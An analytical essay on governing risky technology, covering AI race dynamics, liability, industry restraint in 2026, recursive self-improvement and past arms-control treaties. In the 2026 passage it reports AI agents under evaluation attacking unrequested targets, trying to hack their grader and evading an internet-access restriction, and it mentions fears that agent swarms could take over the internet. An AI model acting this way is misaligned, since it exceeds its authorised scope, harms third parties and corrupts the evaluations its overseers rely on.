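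A policy for steering technology also has to last. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reply to vitalik on d acc*, objects that people would have to keep building only technologies that meet Buterin's criteria, and keep approving of others who do so, long after his present followers are dead. Incentives might change the culture long before then. Cheap defences partly answer this, because someone can buy an air filter without believing in d/acc, but the filter doesn't stop another company from selling a dangerous machine.

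The claim that global coordination can be avoided is therefore only partly right. Countries can do much of the accelerating on their own, and success may reduce how much they need to agree on. But they still need agreements, such as Buterin's computing brake, for whatever defence cannot handle in time.

### Many authorities, none supreme

Polycentric governance offers a way to make some of these agreements without a single ruler. It means government by many overlapping authorities, none of which is supreme. Its best-known source is Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. For example, in the small Alanya fishery, the fishers ran their own rota with some backing from local officials and national law.

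Aleksei Turbov of the University of Cambridge thinks a global version is already developing for artificial intelligence. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,041 policy documents that nine major international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union, produced over a decade. Turbov found that these bodies disagreed about methods but wanted similar things, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and cooperation on security. He had expected rivalry between the United States and China to split them into camps.

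Turbov calls this "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can do the same job. His main example is transparency:

- **APEC**, a forum of Pacific economies, wants human officials to keep the final decision.
- **ASEAN**, the association of Southeast Asian states, wants people to be told when AI affects a decision about them.
- **The African Union** wants explanations that make sense in local cultures.
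- **The G20** group of large economies wants its members to follow shared principles, even if they apply them differently.

He argues that countries can cooperate without identical rules by checking whether each other's rules give equivalent protection. If a political dispute blocks one body, others can continue. This would avoid the single point of failure that worries Hanson. Even weak rules can spread. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were not binding in 2019, but by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline.

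The evidence is stronger for shared aims than for effective control. Policy documents record what organisations want, and governments can endorse accountability without changing what they do. The four approaches to transparency may also not be equivalent. Telling someone that a machine refused her a loan does not give her a way to challenge the decision, and an official who has the final say may never explain it to her.

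Overlapping authorities, like Lerner's independent teams, work best when only one of them needs to succeed. Any one of several bodies can raise the alarm about a cyberattack, but regulating developers is harder because they can move to the country with the weakest rules. Turbov expects cooperation to grow from shared problems such as disease and climate change, where every country can gain. A race for military advantage is more difficult, because each country may gain by breaking the rules. He gives no example of an overlapping authority persuading a leading power to delay or abandon an AI system it wanted.

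## Does market-driven development limit itself?

AI companies held back several of their own systems in 2026, although no international body had the power to make them. If people could count on such restraint, the case for global control would be much weaker. But the claim that market-driven development limits itself can mean either that companies slow down before they do great harm, because harm is bad for business, or that progress slows down by itself, whatever companies want. These claims need separate evidence, because a cautious industry could keep advancing for centuries and a reckless one could run out of ideas next year.

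### Why companies take care

A company that hurts people can lose money. Courts can order it to pay damages, insurers can raise its premiums or refuse to cover it, and customers and staff can leave. A lift manufacturer knows it will face these losses if its cables snap, so it tests the cables first. For most ordinary products these pressures work fairly well, with some help from safety law.

Market incentives limit harm much less well when it falls on outsiders than when it falls on the buyer. A hospital buying an AI system will pay extra for one that keeps patients' records private, but it has little reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger in another country make a pathogen. In *The End of Progress* (2018), John Michael Greer, who writes about ecology and the future of industrial society, imagines a factory that tips a barrel of toxic waste into the river for every pallet of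 goods it ships. The owner makes more money, the customers pay less, and people downstream get ill. A competitor that disposed of its waste properly would have to charge more and would go out of business. Greer concludes that market forces compel businesses to push costs onto other people.

"Compulsory" is too strong, since pollution laws and lawsuits make factories pay many such costs. But those rules come from governments, so they don't show that the market limits itself.

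Even a perfect court could not collect more than a company has. Suppose a company worth US$10 billion runs an experiment that could do US$1,000 billion of damage. If the worst happens, the company loses everything, but that covers at most 1 per cent of the damage, and other people bear the rest.

If a company worth US$10 billion runs an experiment with a 1 per cent chance of causing US$1,000 billion of damage, the expected damage is US$10 billion. But the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most US$100 million. It therefore gains from the experiment if it expects a profit of more than US$100 million, even though the benefits would have to exceed US$10 billion to justify the risk to everyone. It also has no financial reason to spend more than US$100 million on removing the danger, although a precaution costing US$5 billion would still be worthwhile for society.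 A company worth US$1,000 billion would face the full loss, so liability gives large companies much better incentives than start-ups. This makes it harder for the law to keep an industry both safe and decentralised.

Compulsory insurance could close some of the gap. An insurer would have to charge at least US$10 billion to cover the experiment, so the company would either abandon it or make it safer. The insurer could also send its own inspectors. But the insurer must be able to pay out US$1,000 billion. One that can't is in the same position as the company, since it can collect premiums until the accident happens and then go bankrupt. Insurers also base their prices on records of past accidents, and a new technology has few or none.

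Reputation can protect outsiders if a company's staff or customers care about those outsiders. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, relies on this in his "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks these market-like forces are very strong and that people underestimate them.

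In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes this practice but worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. A bigger limitation is that recruits can reward a company only for what they can see, such as a published policy. They may never learn that it quietly dropped a safety test. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

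He does not think any of this is enough. In passages that thezvi quotes, he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he rejects the idea that liability alone could ensure safety. A fault-based rule is also weaker than the one in the example above, because a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing if an accident happened anyway.

### How a race defeats caution

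So far the brakes have failed because somebody else suffers most of the harm. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show that a race can defeat caution even when the developers themselves would suffer from a disaster as well. Their model has several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
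2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

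Suppose first that the *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI has to work for the difference to matter. The cut therefore gains it *εse*/*µ*. But if the team would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

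*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is greater than 1, the teams take every precaution. Safety is therefore higher when skill matters more than risk-taking (a high *µ*), when the teams are less hostile, and when there are fewer of them.

Armstrong and colleagues then ask what happens if the teams know more. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, so the largest possible skill gap is twice what a team can gain by abandoning all precautions.

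| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win when there are many teams. If *µ* is 10, for example, the chance of disaster is about 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

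More surprisingly, information can lead teams to take more risks. A team that doesn't know its relative capability bases its choice on an average of the positions it might be in. If it learns that it is weak, it has a stronger reason to cut safety to make up for this. When everybody's capability is public, the leading team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while a leader that is a full point ahead takes every precaution.

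Less enmity between teams lowers the chance of disaster in every case. With five ignorant teams, halving the enmity cuts that chance from 60 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and they note that teams could also agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow. Merging five teams into two would remove the danger in the first row of the table, but it would also leave fewer people in charge of the technology.

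Nobody knows the real values of *µ* or *e*, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also has only one prize, and precautions in it always slow a developer down. In practice, a developer with an unreliable system may have to stop and repair it, so taking care can sometimes be faster. The developers in the model care about a disaster only as it affects them. They would take even fewer precautions if they ignored most of the damage to outsiders, as the company in the liability example has reason to do.

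### Restraint in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy in a way that fits the result about the leading team. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei's general argument for staying in the race is that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. He may be right, but this kind of reasoning also keeps a developer racing when it sees the danger.

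A more serious test came in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were being evaluated on their hacking skills. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. He says less severe incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

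Both companies then paused some of their work. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in a 31 August post that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training in September, the company paused other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools. According to Reuters, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

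The companies made these decisions before anyone had suffered great harm, and lost time in a very competitive market by doing so. This is evidence for the first sense of "self-limiting". But the early pauses were short, and each followed an accident. The faults were also ones that customers would dislike. A business doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as moral reasons to hold the model back. A harder test of whether companies limit themselves would be a model that served its customers perfectly and endangered only other people.

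Amodei's September essay is evidence against relying on such decisions. He wrote that the industry must slow down because AI had begun to help build its successors, and because a more capable swarm could do far more damage than the one in July. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a "botnet", a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

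Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

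Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which is understandable because a company cannot coordinate alone. Amodei also noted that some useful agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. But the first step is only a check on what companies do, and the two steps that would slow the race both require agreement. By Amodei's own account, the market therefore cannot produce the slowdown he thinks necessary.

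The first step could also increase risk-taking. Evaluators who report a company's precautions can help its rivals trust it. But if they also reveal how capable its models are, a rival may learn that it is only slightly behind, which is when the race model predicts the most risk-taking. Ideally, evaluators would report precautions without revealing capabilities, but this is hard because the precautions a model needs depend on what it can do.

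Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Doing so would protect people from misuse of a released model, but it would not prevent an accident inside a laboratory, which is how the July attack began.

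Governments were less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to shut China out of AI governance. Alberto also mentions the suspicion that the essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share offering. A leading company does have something to gain from limits that preserve the current order among competitors, though that doesn't make the danger less real.

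Investment in the industry continued. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed draft papers for its share sale and that xAI had raised US$20 billion, partly to expand its infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about US$725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Data centres also run existing products and safety tests, so this spending does not prove recklessness. But investors who have paid for them will expect a return, which makes a long pause more expensive for a company that chooses one.

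On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, watching for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and deals with any faults.
3. An independent outsider audits or evaluates the controls.
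4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is entirely voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It fits on a single page, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company can choose both. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could make the audits more comparable. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

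By November, in his second essay, Amodei was proposing laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He also proposed "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules to pace development generally. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also wrote, as quoted by thezvi, that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

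Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Thezvi welcomed this but thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the full access it had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubted that written risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to get round them. He said that Anthropic had written one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and kept a separate policy for itself. If companies that favour evaluation are unwilling to give full access, those that dislike it are unlikely to volunteer more.

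The events of 2026 support a modest version of the first sense. Companies slow down when a fault is visible, the blame is clear and the delay is short. None committed to a long delay that its competitors did not share.

### Are ideas running out?

The second sense of "self-limiting" doesn't depend on anybody's caution. The best evidence for it comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from a simple relationship that many economic models share:

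growth from ideas = number of researchers × productivity of each researcher

The number of researchers here is an "effective" number, which measures total research effort. If this number rises while growth stays constant, each researcher must be contributing less to growth. Bloom and his fellow economists compared the two for a range of industries, products and firms, and found the same pattern everywhere they looked.

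The clearest example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's productivity has therefore fallen by about 94 per cent over roughly four decades, which means it has halved about every ten years.

Ideas can become harder to find without running out. Chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate because companies kept hiring more researchers. With only the research effort of the early 1970s, chips would still have improved, but more and more slowly. The finding supports the idea that development limits itself, but only on the condition that progress slows when society can no longer expand research effort.

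Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the research, questions why a constant percentage should be the benchmark. Doubling from a thousand components adds a thousand, while doubling from a billion adds a billion, so modern researchers are far more productive when measured by the number of components added. Percentages are the better measure of whether exponential growth can continue, but they can miss dangers. One more recipe for a pathogen could be dangerous even if it adds almost nothing to biological knowledge.

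Greer goes further, calling technological progress a "temporary, self-limiting process" and expecting its costs to overtake its benefits. Working engineers invented the steam engine in their spare time with ordinary tools. Nuclear fission took the resources of a rich country, and he thinks commercial fusion is too expensive for anyone. Medicine likewise went from cheap sanitation and vaccines to research that costs billions and may benefit few people. He also cites Jonathan Huebner's study of patents, which put the peak of innovation in the last quarter of the nineteenth century.

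There is good evidence that research is becoming more expensive, and Bloom and his colleagues measured this more carefully than Greer did. But the claim that progress will therefore stop is not well supported. A chip factory costs far more than a workshop, but billions of customers share that cost. Patents are a poor measure of the overall rate of progress because a trivial improvement counts as much as a major discovery. Greer's sequence of energy technologies also leaves out solar panels, which became much cheaper.

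Greer's second argument is that more complex technology gives companies more ways to push costs onto the economy, society and the natural world, until one of these breaks down and production stops. In his words, progress in a market economy is "self-terminating, and ends in collapse". This is almost the opposite of the first sense of self-limitation, because the market stops only after it has done great harm. Greer adds that regulation strict enough to prevent the harm would make progress unprofitable. That may be true of some industries, but companies can also respond to regulation by finding cleaner methods, as manufacturers did when they replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

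Some on the left blame capitalism, rather than natural limits, for slowing technological progress. In their 2013 *#Accelerate* manifesto, the political theorists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued that capitalism had once developed technology rapidly but was now holding it back. They cited patent wars, monopolies and the effort companies put into slightly better consumer gadgets. Their "left accelerationism" would keep the technology capitalism has built and use more democratic economic planning to redirect it towards collective goals.

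Investment in AI since then counts against the claim that capitalism cannot pursue ambitious technology. The claim about the direction of development holds up better, because some inventions, such as vaccines for diseases that may never break out, are less profitable than others of equal value. But if Williams and Srnicek are right, the market unintentionally slows development, and removing it would speed development up. A planned economy that pursued dangerous technologies faster would need more restraint than the present system, though its planners might be better placed to impose it.

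### Does AI research feed on itself?

AI progress shows no sign of slowing so far. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and other estimates since then put the doubling time nearer to four months. The tests mostly cover software and reasoning, and progress on messier work may be slower.

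Progress can stay fast even as ideas become harder to find, if the effort behind it grows fast enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that each year the number of staff at leading AI companies has doubled or tripled and the world's stock of AI chips has more than tripled. Companies can't keep increasing their effort this fast for long by hiring people. A company with 1,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would have 59 million after a decade.

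AI might escape this limit by doing the research itself. Better models would then make better algorithms, which would make better models, and so on. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors ask when this loop would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would speed up even if the number of people and chips stayed the same. In the simplest version of their model, it happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

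return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

The first quantity compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly trebled each year, so Cunningham and his colleagues set it at 1. They estimate the third at about 6.5 from the historical relationship between computing power and a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The second is largely unknown, but the condition shows how large it would have to be:

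1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

A one-point gain on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

To see how near the industry is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's own engineers reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, well short of the threshold of 15 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

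Nine per cent is an average, so the recent rate could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the rate over those points would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. But Cunningham and his colleagues think that the engineers probably overestimated their gain. If it was really twofold, even eight points would bring the rate to only 9 per cent. Engineers' work is also only part of research, which needs chips for experiments too. Cunningham and his colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not yet under way but that the loop seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had risen a hundredfold in six months.

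This is consistent with Amodei's statement that AI was already speeding up its own development, because AI can make researchers faster while progress still depends on hiring more people and buying more chips. He fears what will happen if that dependence ends.

Several obstacles could also stop a self-sustaining acceleration soon after it began. Suppose that training a model takes two stages, each of which uses 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. Even if AI makes that stage a hundred times as efficient, the total falls only from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency almost doubles, but further improvements to the second stage add very little. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think that AI may improve quickly at software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at work that is harder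 to judge.

Funding is another possible limit. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold each year, but outside investors still pay for most of their spending. If investors lost confidence, research could slow suddenly for reasons that had little to do with safety or a shortage of ideas. Local opposition can also slow development, although this is a political limit rather than a market one. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

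### What would still need coordination

Companies reliably slow down before doing great harm only when the victims can identify the company, the damage is smaller than its assets, and a delay doesn't give a rival a decisive lead. If these conditions always held, governments would need little more than courts and ordinary safety law. International agreements could leave out the dangers that meet the conditions and concentrate on the rest. A government acting alone can also strengthen companies' incentives to slow down, for example by requiring insurance, though a company that finds the rules too expensive may move its work abroad.

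A halt in progress would remove the need to control a dangerous technology only if it came before that technology arrived. Nuclear weapons, for example, would remain dangerous even if nobody ever improved them again. A halt after that point would also give followers time to catch up, so the number of groups with a given weapon might rise. The main advantage of a halt is that negotiators would no longer have to write rules for a technology that might change before they finished.

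If costs rose without halting development, and only a few companies or countries could afford to stay at the frontier, inspectors would have fewer places to watch and an agreement would need fewer parties. But fewer people would also control the most powerful systems, with or without an agreement.

A self-sustaining acceleration would make coordination more urgent and harder. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small difference in technical skill between developers could become a large difference in power. A state that broke an agreement might then be too far ahead for others to punish, so the parties would have to agree, and set up their inspections, before the acceleration began. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much of their research AI now does and how they divide their spending between people and computing, to give warning of an acceleration. But a company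 could also use these figures to estimate how far behind its rivals it was. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a company that learns it is behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

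## Have international agreements held back powerful technologies?

Governments have often tried to restrain dangerous technologies through international agreements, always without a world government. Some of these agreements worked very well, others failed badly, and the most ambitious never came into force.

| Agreement | What it restricted | Who could inspect | What states gave up | What happened |
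|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | All dangerous atomic work | An international body that owned the plants | National atomic programmes and the veto on punishment | The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | New nuclear arsenals | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | For most members, the right to build a bomb and keep their nuclear plants private | Nine states have nuclear weapons |
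| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Nobody | The weapons, but no privacy | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy ozone | No inspectorate, but scientists can measure the air | The freedom to make and trade these chemicals | Members phased out about 99 per cent of them |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Their stockpiles and the privacy of their chemical plants | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles, but some attacks continued |

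### The plan for international ownership

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, led a committee to propose how to control them. Its expert advisers, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, took many of their ideas from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, they rejected the obvious solution of leaving atomic plants in national hands and sending inspectors to check them. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended.

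The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material, while countries kept safer activities such as medical research. Inspectors would no longer need to judge a country's motives, because any uranium mine run by a country would be a violation whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and could seize the plants on theirs and start building bombs too. The plan relied on early detection and the threat of retaliation, so it didn't need a world army.

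President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added a demand that any violator be punished without fail, and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to escape punishment. Acheson thought the addition useless and dangerous, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the treaty's terms. Under Baruch's version, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

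Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also refused to give up the veto. The American plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and give up its own programme while its rival still had the bomb, whereas under Gromyko's the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

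The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A compromise on the veto might not have saved the plan. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had given him a good description of the American bomb. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific during the negotiations. The failure is still informative because the conditions looked unusually favourable, with only one nuclear-armed state and very few plants to take over. But with only one nuclear power, the parties also had very unequal things to give up. The two countries agreed on serious limits only later, when each could destroy the other.

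### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are now nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 parties. It lets the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, provided they negotiate towards disarmament. The other parties promise not to acquire any and let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. In return, they may have civilian nuclear power. A party can leave with three months' notice. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was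 leaving and tested a bomb three years later.

Kennedy was warning of what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the difference between his numbers and the actual number doesn't measure the treaty's effect. West Germany and Japan had less need for a bomb because the United States promised to defend them. American pressure also stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. But the treaty made this pressure more effective, because it gave governments an agreed rule to enforce and some assurance that their neighbours were following it.

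Inspections had a serious gap at first because the IAEA mainly checked the materials and plants that governments declared. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme alongside declared sites that inspectors visited regularly, and the agency learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, the agency's board approved an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and ask for more information, though countries can choose whether to accept it.

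The IAEA cannot punish anyone, so individual states have sometimes used force. In June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States joined in nine days later. A treaty with inspections can still lead to war, because someone has to decide how to respond to the inspectors' findings.

The two superpowers also limited their own arsenals. In 1963 they agreed with Britain to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from far away. They left out underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. A 1987 treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and let each side's inspectors watch the other side destroy its missiles. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.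 Most of these cuts came after the Cold War had ended, so the treaties alone don't explain them. Some of the treaties later collapsed, including the 1987 one, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

### Two bans on poisons and germs

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions ban a whole class of weapon for everyone. Of the two, only the chemical weapons convention has inspectors.

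Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines but secretly worked on weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet programme. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

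Member states then spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose the secrets of honest drug companies and defence laboratories. This concern was reasonable, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a cheat can destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. Still, inspections might have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide.

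The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and now has 193 parties. They declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified that all of it was destroyed. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. A member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's council can stop it. No member has used this power, partly because an accusation that proved wrong would be embarrassing.

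The declarations made under the Chemical Weapons Convention were not complete. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine again. In 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which had announced the year before that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons.

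Inspection worked much better for eliminating large stockpiles than for finding small hidden ones. It was not the only reason the chemical convention did better than the biological one. Governments signed the chemical convention after the Cold War had ended, when armies had come to see their ageing chemical shells as a dangerous nuisance. But OPCW inspections did give members good evidence that their rivals were destroying thousands of tonnes of weapons, while members of the biological convention had to rely on each other's promises.

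### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol restrains industry rather than armies. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The first version of the protocol, signed in 1987, required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out and added other chemicals.

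The Montreal Protocol's trade measures made it costly to stay outside. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and then stop selling to them. A treaty with this rule becomes more attractive as more countries join. Suppose that staying out saves a country 2 units in the cost of new equipment, but that it would lose 5 units if every trading partner joined. If partners accounting for half of its trade have joined, it loses 2.5 units by staying out, so it does better to join. Joining becomes the better choice once that share passes 40 per cent. Poorer countries also got an extra ten years to comply and a fund to pay for the change.

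Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Scientists advising the UN reported in 2023 that members had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned ozone-depleting chemicals, and that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors of its own, but violations can be detected because the banned gases can be measured in the air. In 2018, American scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

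### What makes control easier

These cases suggest four features that help an agreement succeed:

- **Few producers.** Negotiators have fewer parties to satisfy and inspectors have fewer places to watch. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs.
- **Visible facilities.** Governments can see missile silos from space, and enriching uranium usually takes a large plant. A biological weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory.
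- **Cheap substitutes.** Countries give up a technology more easily if something else does the same job. Refrigerators work without CFCs, and for some American allies, a promise of protection took the place of a bomb.
- **Little military value.** Trained soldiers with masks and suits can survive most chemical attacks, which makes these weapons less useful in war between modern armies. Many of the recent violations were attacks on people without protection.

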